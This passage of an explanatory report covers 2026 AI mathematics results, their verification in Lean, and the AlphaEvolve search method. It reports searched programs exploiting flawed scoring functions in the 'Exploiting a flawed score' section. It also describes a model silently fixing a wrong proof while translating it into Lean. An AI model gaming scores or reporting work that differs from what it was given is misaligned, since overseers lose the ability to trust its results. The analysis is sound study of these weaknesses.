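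That price leaves out the problems that Astra tried and failed to solve, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the announcement. At $200 per problem, the search would have cost $20,000 per result if OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems, but only $400 if it had tried 20. The announcement is consistent with either case, so it shows that such results can be cheap once a model finds the right approach, but gives little information about how often that happens.

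Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also describes complaints about how the ten results credited earlier work. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his and presented it as new, which he called research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step towards the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those papers, but he blamed the publicity for claiming that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI changed that wording. It replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates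 to the paper.

The theorems are still true, but these complaints affect what we can infer from them about a model's reasoning. A problem that had been open for fifty years may have become much easier in 2019 because somebody published half of the solution. A model that has read the recent literature would then solve it far more often than the problem's age suggests. Combining two papers that no human had combined is still useful work, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative as well as elementary.

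### Manuscripts by the hundred

In September OpenAI said that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. Mathematicians complained that nobody could check the claim. The company then formed an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

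OpenAI published the results on 6 October as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published estimates of the computing power used but not the prompts, and that the advisory group has not endorsed the findings.

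If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. This is only a rough estimate of its success rate because a family may cover several problems, OpenAI released only the results it judged significant, and some of the proofs may be wrong. The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the whole search used about 32 hours per family.

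Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation by then. The 11 preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes came from the same release. Three withdrawals out of 722 should not be treated as an error rate, since specialists could hardly have read most of the manuscripts in a day.

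More results followed on 26 October, including a claimed proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society that week, where many complained about nearly unreadable papers and secrecy. For instance, OpenAI had not released its written proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists mathematically.

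### The Navier–Stokes search

OpenAI's largest known search was for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Six were still open in the summer of 2026.

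The official description of the problem offers four statements to prove. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space and in space that repeats itself, respectively. Under C and D, a flow can break down in those two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. Proving C is easier than proving that an unforced flow can break down in unlimited space, which would also prove C because the force can be zero. A proof of C with a nonzero force would meet the official terms but leave open whether an unforced flow can break down.

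OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one attempt. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, using a new model that had been in training since 28 August. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so for Navier–Stokes some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

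OpenAI also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that a singularity can form without any outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. They asked groups of agents to try different approaches, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and shared them with the other groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

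On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group that had grown to roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof of C that also covers D. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite. The terms of the equations become enormous near the centre but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

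The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems combined. Epoch AI's test on unsolved problems allows a model one million tokens per attempt, so the Navier–Stokes work used as many tokens as 130,000 full-length attempts. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

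The agents found the argument, but people picked the problems and the versions, included Euler as an easier case, noticed that its solution made Navier–Stokes look promising, and decided when groups should share ideas. OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems open at the time. Counting those as five failures of the same kind would be unfair, because the agents had moved to Navier–Stokes before the 88 hours were up.

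The agents also started from substantial human progress. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that the Euler equations break down inside a cylinder. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a different method in his 2021 dissertation and then with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. It builds a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 the two had used it to show that a version of the Euler equations breaks down, but combining the layers produced a force that was not smooth. The remaining step towards statement C was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

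### Who should get the credit?

The rumour OpenAI heard was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had spent most of a year extending the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By 22 August they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They published it on 7 September, earlier than they wanted, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result.

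In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions where he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts. He says he got no answer, and he did not claim to know that OpenAI had done so.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It pointed out that the proofs differ a lot, and that its Euler result needs no outside force while theirs does. It recognised their priority for the forced Euler result and said it had offered a joint announcement. Quanta Magazine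 reported that the parties gave different accounts of their conversations.

Beyond the prize, the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). It also affects what the run shows about reasoning, because if the model had learned something from the drafts, part of the search would have been done before the first agent started. The public evidence doesn't show that this happened, and the differences between the proofs are some evidence against it.

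An accurate rumour is valuable even if it contains no mathematics, because it is evidence that current models can solve a problem. A company needs to know this before it spends millions of dollars on an attempt. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to look for it.

The search for an unforced breakdown went on. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper which claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. That would answer the question that statement C leaves open. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported a few days later that nobody outside the team had confirmed it, and that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. (Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day,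 made with Claude.)

### Fewer attempts or larger searches?

The record suggests that better models need fewer attempts at a given problem. OpenAI's First Proof model solved two of ten lemmas at first and about five of the same ten after further training, although people were helping it. Aletheia found apparently new answers to 0.6% of its problems in December 2025, and ten months later OpenAI's model produced publishable results for roughly 9% of a different list. The two lists are not comparable, and the companies chose and judged them differently, but the later results are also much more important mathematically. Feng and colleagues describe some of Aletheia's successes as student exercises, a description that would not fit the unit-distance disproof.

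Navier–Stokes doesn't contradict this, because the company used its best model on a much harder problem. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours. On Navier–Stokes, ten thousand agents working for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or 176 times as many, though the real figure was lower because many agents joined late. Suppose a better model raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from one in a thousand to one in ten on some problem. The average number of attempts needed then falls from 1,000 to 10. But if the company turns to a problem where p is one in ten thousand, it will need 10,000 attempts on average, so its biggest search will be larger and more expensive than before.

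It is harder to say how much of the Navier–Stokes success came from the model and how much from the size of the search. The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on one another's results. The run led to one published proof, but counting it as a single attempt would ignore the vast number of ideas the agents must have abandoned. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to run an older model with the same 10,000 agents, or the new model with only 100, and its account includes neither comparison. Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős conjectures does hold the budget fixed, and the newest model led on it, but with only two successes.

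In one of the smaller comparisons in Liu's notes, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while Rethlas found a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas is a program in which GPT-5.5 writes proofs and a verifier sends them back for correction. In another comparison, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a theorem in geometry, even with an expert's guidance. Pharos, which organises many agents into something like a research group, used Astra to find one on its own in 20 hours. Liu worked on these systems and selected the examples, so they can't show how often the extra organisation helps. They do suggest that the model alone isn't responsible for everything a large group of agents achieves.

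Tao told Johnson that human experts are like mountain climbers who patiently scout out the terrain, and he contrasted climbing with jumping. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents made the difficult jumps, but people put the Euler equations on the list and recognized what to try next once the Euler problem was solved.

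## Checking proofs by computer

Five mathematicians could not agree on whether Aletheia's proof for Erdős problem 1051 was complete. If Aletheia had written the proof in Lean, a program could have checked this. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can check every result. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to check that this is the statement they care about and work out why it is true.

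### From statement to kernel

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* starts with the statement 2 = 2 and puts the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean lets the writer continue after a "sorry" but flags the theorem as unfinished. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that mathematicians could do the same with the Riemann hypothesis, leaving its proof as a "sorry" while they rigorously formalised results that depend on it.

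The statement relies on definitions, which fix the exact meaning of words such as "prime". Most come from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The proof may use theorems from the library, as well as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three axioms are standard. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

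When somebody compiles the file, Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small component, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof.

The writer of a proof can get around this check by adding a convenient axiom, or by using one of a few commands that make Lean accept something the kernel has not examined. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on 100 conjectures, lists these workarounds. They are easy to spot because Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, and an unfinished "sorry" shows up as an axiom too.

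The kernel could also be wrong. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of these checkers, runs them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

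### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

None of this protects against a badly written statement. The following one is meant to express the twin prime conjecture, a famously hard problem which claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
```

Here ℕ means the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". In words, for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p is at most 2. Primes larger than 2 are odd, so two different ones can't be closer than 2, and the statement looks right.

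It is easy to prove. The natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5, for example, as 0. Because there are infinitely many primes, the proof can pick a prime q larger than N and a prime p larger than q. Then q − p is 0, which is at most 2. Every step is valid, and every kernel would accept the proof. Replacing the last condition with q = p + 2 gives the real conjecture, and this proof no longer works.

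A statement can also assume something impossible. If a theorem assumes a number that is both greater and less than zero, any conclusion follows, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* looked for such flaws by having one model translate each Lean statement back into English, with instructions not to repair it. Another model compared the translation with the original statement and listed differences, such as a missing hypothesis or "for some" in place of "for every". This catches some errors, but the result then depends on an LLM judge with its own false positive rate, as well as on a nearly perfect proof checker.

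### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these methods so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how far the number of primes up to x differs from a simple estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error in the estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

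*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) reports that in August Alpöge and a co-author, Furman, published a proof, found by an unreleased version of Claude, that more than 67.25% of the zeros in question lie on this line. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof for all the zeros. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, but no ordinary written proof.

The work took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times, and Claude then supplied key steps. One step concerned a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested making the chain's length grow as the square root of a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote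 that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not mastered the mathematics of those parts. He warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The Lean and Mathlib communities tested the code against four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on the Xena Project blog on 12 November. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the day after the release, declares that the proof meets all four:

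| Criterion | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The statement is correct | Mathlib already contained one, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement |
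| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

People have to check the first criterion, but they have little to read. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The true zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1. A reader needs to know both Lean and number theory to check details like this.

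The third criterion is needed in addition to the first because a Lean file can run code while it compiles, and malicious code could change how Lean interprets a statement. To prevent this, one of the comparison programs, comparator, compiles the proof in an isolated environment, exports it as plain data, and checks the data elsewhere against a trusted copy of the statement. A claimed solution to a Millennium problem warrants this precaution, which Lean's reference manual says should be needed only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards.

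For the fourth criterion, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replayed all 175,187 files through the kernel. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found the five main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms. The theorems also cover a generalised Riemann hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family.

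It is hard to see what mistake could survive all this. The Fields medallist James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but under its rules a proof must be published, wait at least two years and be generally accepted before the institute considers awarding the prize. The listing therefore doesn't show whether Clay doubts the proof.

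### What people have understood so far

On the day of the release, nobody, including Alpöge, understood the whole argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

Some of that work went quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that they had made with Claude, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original and that independent checks accepted them. Alpöge had admitted that his code was full of garbage, so its original length was a poor measure of how deep the argument is. (He had also mentioned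 a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later described as a joke, although some news reports still repeat the figure.)

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict, since a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size. This conflict leads to estimates that involve the exponent 1/2.

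Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his account. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other groups have posted expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with a lot of help from AI, but Root.cz reported at the end of November that no full independent human review had taken place.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its main result. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. A single zero off the line would eventually make this sum swing above a certain limit. So if the sum always stays below that limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

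The note proves this "if" using only mathematics known before 20 November. It does not prove the hard part, that the sum stays below the limit, which uses the chain of theta lifts. Holtz relies on the Lean code for that. By early December, specialists had an outline and a short proof of one part, but the hardest part still depended mainly on a computer check.

### When the code and the paper differ

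The Riemann proof began as code without a paper. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as Lean code, after a model had translated the written argument into Lean, a process known as autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code does not confirm the written argument.

In a school-level example, GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that compiled. The Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

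Requiring only that the code compiles encourages a model to repair mistakes in the written proof or choose an easier route. The resulting code can help establish whether the theorem is true, but not whether the written proof is sound.

One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about an equation containing a smooth function F, and it bounds the solution and the solution's first m derivatives. The paper's bound depends on F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code depends on the first m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because a function can have small derivatives up to order m + 4 and a very large one of order m + 5.

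The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and show that each wave contributes at most a constant times

1 / (1 + |k|)^r, where r = (number of derivatives of F) − m − 1

Here |k| is the size of the pair. In two dimensions the sum of these contributions is finite whenever r is greater than 2. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives, so r = 3, which is enough. The Lean proof uses m + 5, so r = 4, which also works but requires more derivatives than necessary. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks correct at this step, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it.

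Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on the effect of pressure where the two versions differ in both the result and the method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and casts no doubt on the theorem. But if it is right, no computer has checked the proof in the paper, so referees have to read it as they would any other.

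The three also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve in every case. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it gives little idea of how often a model mistranslates an ordinary paper. The examples are better evidence that mistranslation is a real problem.

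Buckmaster and Alpöge's paper on fluids with no outside force has a more basic gap because its numerical certificate is missing. In proofs of this type, a computer usually calculates an approximate solution with guaranteed limits on its error, and the rest of the argument shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Until the certificate is public, outsiders can at most confirm that the fluid breaks down if the calculation is right. Hindustan Times also reported in late November that no outsider had confirmed that the paper's formal statement matches the real problem.

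### Disagreement about the statement

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the corresponding Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists mathematically, without simplifying approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). In an announcement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI said its model wrote a proof of existence on 9 September and finished a Lean version on 16 October.

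OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied that the code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. They kept the proof private at first, then released it later that month after protests. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile post on the same blog, notes that the physicists' assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims.

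Another of the blog's posts, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence". This means, roughly, showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without showing much about what the limit is like. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. If the post is right, the Lean code could be flawless and OpenAI would still be wrong to say that it had solved part of the Millennium problem. Jaffe sat on the committee, so its members presumably knew about the condition, and the objection may not be decisive.

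Nobody claims to have proved the mass gap. The existence proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

### Has the bottleneck gone?

Translating a good written proof into Lean, which is one part of checking it, no longer has to take years. In 2024 Buzzard began a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a several-year grant. At first he planned to assume mathematics from before about the 1980s without proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed the whole project in eleven days, producing some fourteen million lines of Lean. We learn little from this case about how hard it is to state a theorem correctly in Lean or to understand a proof, because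 this theorem's statement is very short and mathematicians had accepted its proof since the 1990s.

Most new AI mathematics is still published without a proof that a computer can check. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), only 127 of OpenAI's 722 October papers included code for this check. Experts must also confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and the time this takes varies greatly. For the Riemann hypothesis, the whole check took a day because specialists had agreed on a formal statement long before anyone had a proof. For Yang–Mills, the committee took about two weeks after the announcement, and a dispute remains. Checks in a new field, where nobody has yet agreed on the formal definitions, will probably be more like the one for Yang–Mills.

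*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) discusses the "semantic gap", the question of what a formal proof has formalised, and argues that producing proofs is not enough to give mathematicians something they can trust and reuse. People still have to check the statement and its definitions. This is much less work than reading the proof, but mistakes in this check can do as much damage.

### Proof digestion

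A correct proof can also be of little use to people until somebody works out why it succeeds, which Terence Tao has described as digesting the proof. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains why AI proofs need so much digesting. A person who proves a theorem spends months on approaches that fail, learns why they fail, and knows which steps are essential and which are technical details. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of the proof, and some of it normally appears in the published paper. Readers of an AI proof often have to reconstruct this knowledge themselves.

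One of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page.

Whether discovery includes understanding the proof depends on what the proof is for. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis holds. Once the hypothesis is proved, those results no longer depend on an unproved claim, even if nobody can explain the proof. But almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard said that many mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. A proof can also supply methods for other problems, but only if a person or a system can identify those methods in it.

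AI may speed this up too. Claude helped to cut the Riemann code by 99.6% within five days. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further zeta functions, which suggests that somebody already understood it well enough to reuse it. The best argument that understanding is now the bottleneck is that models can write a thousand-page exposition much faster than anyone can read it, though this could change if they learn to write a half-page summary first.

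### Formal proofs about the physical world

Axiom Math's extension relies on three extra axioms, each standing in for a theorem from the literature. An independent check found that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Someone must still confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem, but this has a definite answer. Mathematicians could eventually replace the axioms with formal proofs.

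In science, some of the axioms would be claims about the world, which can't be replaced by proofs. For example, physicists could use PhysLean, an existing formal library, to derive Mercury's extra motion by assuming Newton's law and the existence of the planet Vulcan. Lean would accept a correct derivation from these assumptions, and also a correct one from general relativity without Vulcan. Both theorems would be true, because each is only a claim about what follows from its assumptions.

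Formalising a scientific argument can still be worthwhile. It exposes errors in the derivation and forces the writer to list every assumption, which helps in choosing what to test. It can also reveal that two assumptions contradict each other, but only if someone checks for this, because Lean will accept a proof of any statement from contradictory assumptions.

A formal argument that ripasudil helps patients might assume that the drug increases phagocytosis in the eye as it does in a dish, and that this slows the loss of sight. The conclusion would then follow in a couple of lines. Nearly all the doubt about the drug concerns those two assumptions, which the kernel would accept without checking.

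## Research ideas tested by running code

In some fields, a computer can test an idea directly by running code, which it can't do for an assumption about what a drug does in the eye. If someone proposes a faster way to multiply matrices or a better way to detect LLM-written text, running the program shows how well it works, at least on the chosen test cases. Each test may take only seconds, and nobody has to read the candidates that fail.

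### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses LLMs to improve a computer program little by little. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function that runs any program and returns one or more numbers.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
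3. An LLM proposes changes to the chosen program, as a list of lines to replace and their replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps some variety as well as the highest scorers, which lets the search return to an approach that looked weaker at first.

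The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers), which uses 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. For 56 years nobody had improved on Strassen's method for complex numbers, except with methods that don't extend to larger matrices. The scoring function rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole number or half, so that a small numerical error could not make a wrong method look right.

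AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to the starting program to get there. Suppose that each useful change has a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt. If the score rises after every useful change, the search needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,500 in total. An LLM that had to make all 15 changes at once would succeed, on average, once in 10^30 attempts. The example leaves out the dead ends that real searches run into, but it shows why the formulas for independent attempts don't apply when each attempt starts from the results of earlier ones.

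This only works if the score gives partial credit. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so they used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful.

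### What an attempt costs

One LLM call can start a much larger conventional search. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a good construction and didn't need to understand how it was found, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and could examine millions of possibilities.

Better models need fewer calls. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small LLMs and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. But AlphaEvolve can also edit whole files and gives the LLM more information, so better models explain only part of the difference. Georgiev and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a single problem about an inequality, with 50 runs of a cheap model and 20 of an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and the ratio tended to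 be larger on harder problems. But its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so it was the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total.

The better choice also depends on the cost of scoring. Suppose a call costs 1 unit with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, and scoring a program costs c. If the cheap model needs twice as many calls, its total cost is proportional to 2(1 + c), compared with 20 + c for the expensive model, so the expensive model is cheaper overall once c exceeds 18. Scoring can easily cost that much, since Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on one candidate. On some problems the cheap model isn't an option. In a problem about Nikodym sets (sets of points that meet a condition on lines), it never found the most elaborate constructions.

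Georgiev and colleagues reported their failures as well as their successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team took a day or two, often without being experts in the field. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's version.

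Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve works best on constructions that existing ideas could already reach, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Its results also depend on what people tell it. In one version of the Nikodym problem, the aim was to leave out as many of q² points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it reached the full amount. The hint contained no method, but being told that a solution existed was enough, as with the rumour that preceded OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search.

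Mathematicians can also use such a search to test a conjectured inequality. Terence Tao says in a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026) that mathematicians can now quickly look for counterexamples. A counterexample disproves the inequality, but a failed search only makes it more plausible.

### Exploiting a flawed score

A search that tries thousands of programs is also likely to find ones that exploit any mistake in the scoring function, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the scoring function checked a condition only at certain points, when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a curve must never fall below zero, but the function checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. A program can then produce a curve that dips below zero between those points. If the dips improve the score, later rounds will build on them. Other searches exploited the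 mistakes of a cheap LLM in the set-up, or drifted towards trivial solutions.

A mathematician can often catch this by checking the winning construction exactly, but preventing it takes more work. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if Georgiev and colleagues counted only the time needed to write the first version of a problem, and the experts spent those months revising theirs after seeing early results. Either way, part of the human effort goes into writing the verifier, and defining success exactly can be hard even in mathematics.

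### Do promising ideas survive testing?

In most AI research, testing an idea means writing a lot of code and running experiments for weeks. Judging ideas by reading them would take much less time and effort. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well this works.

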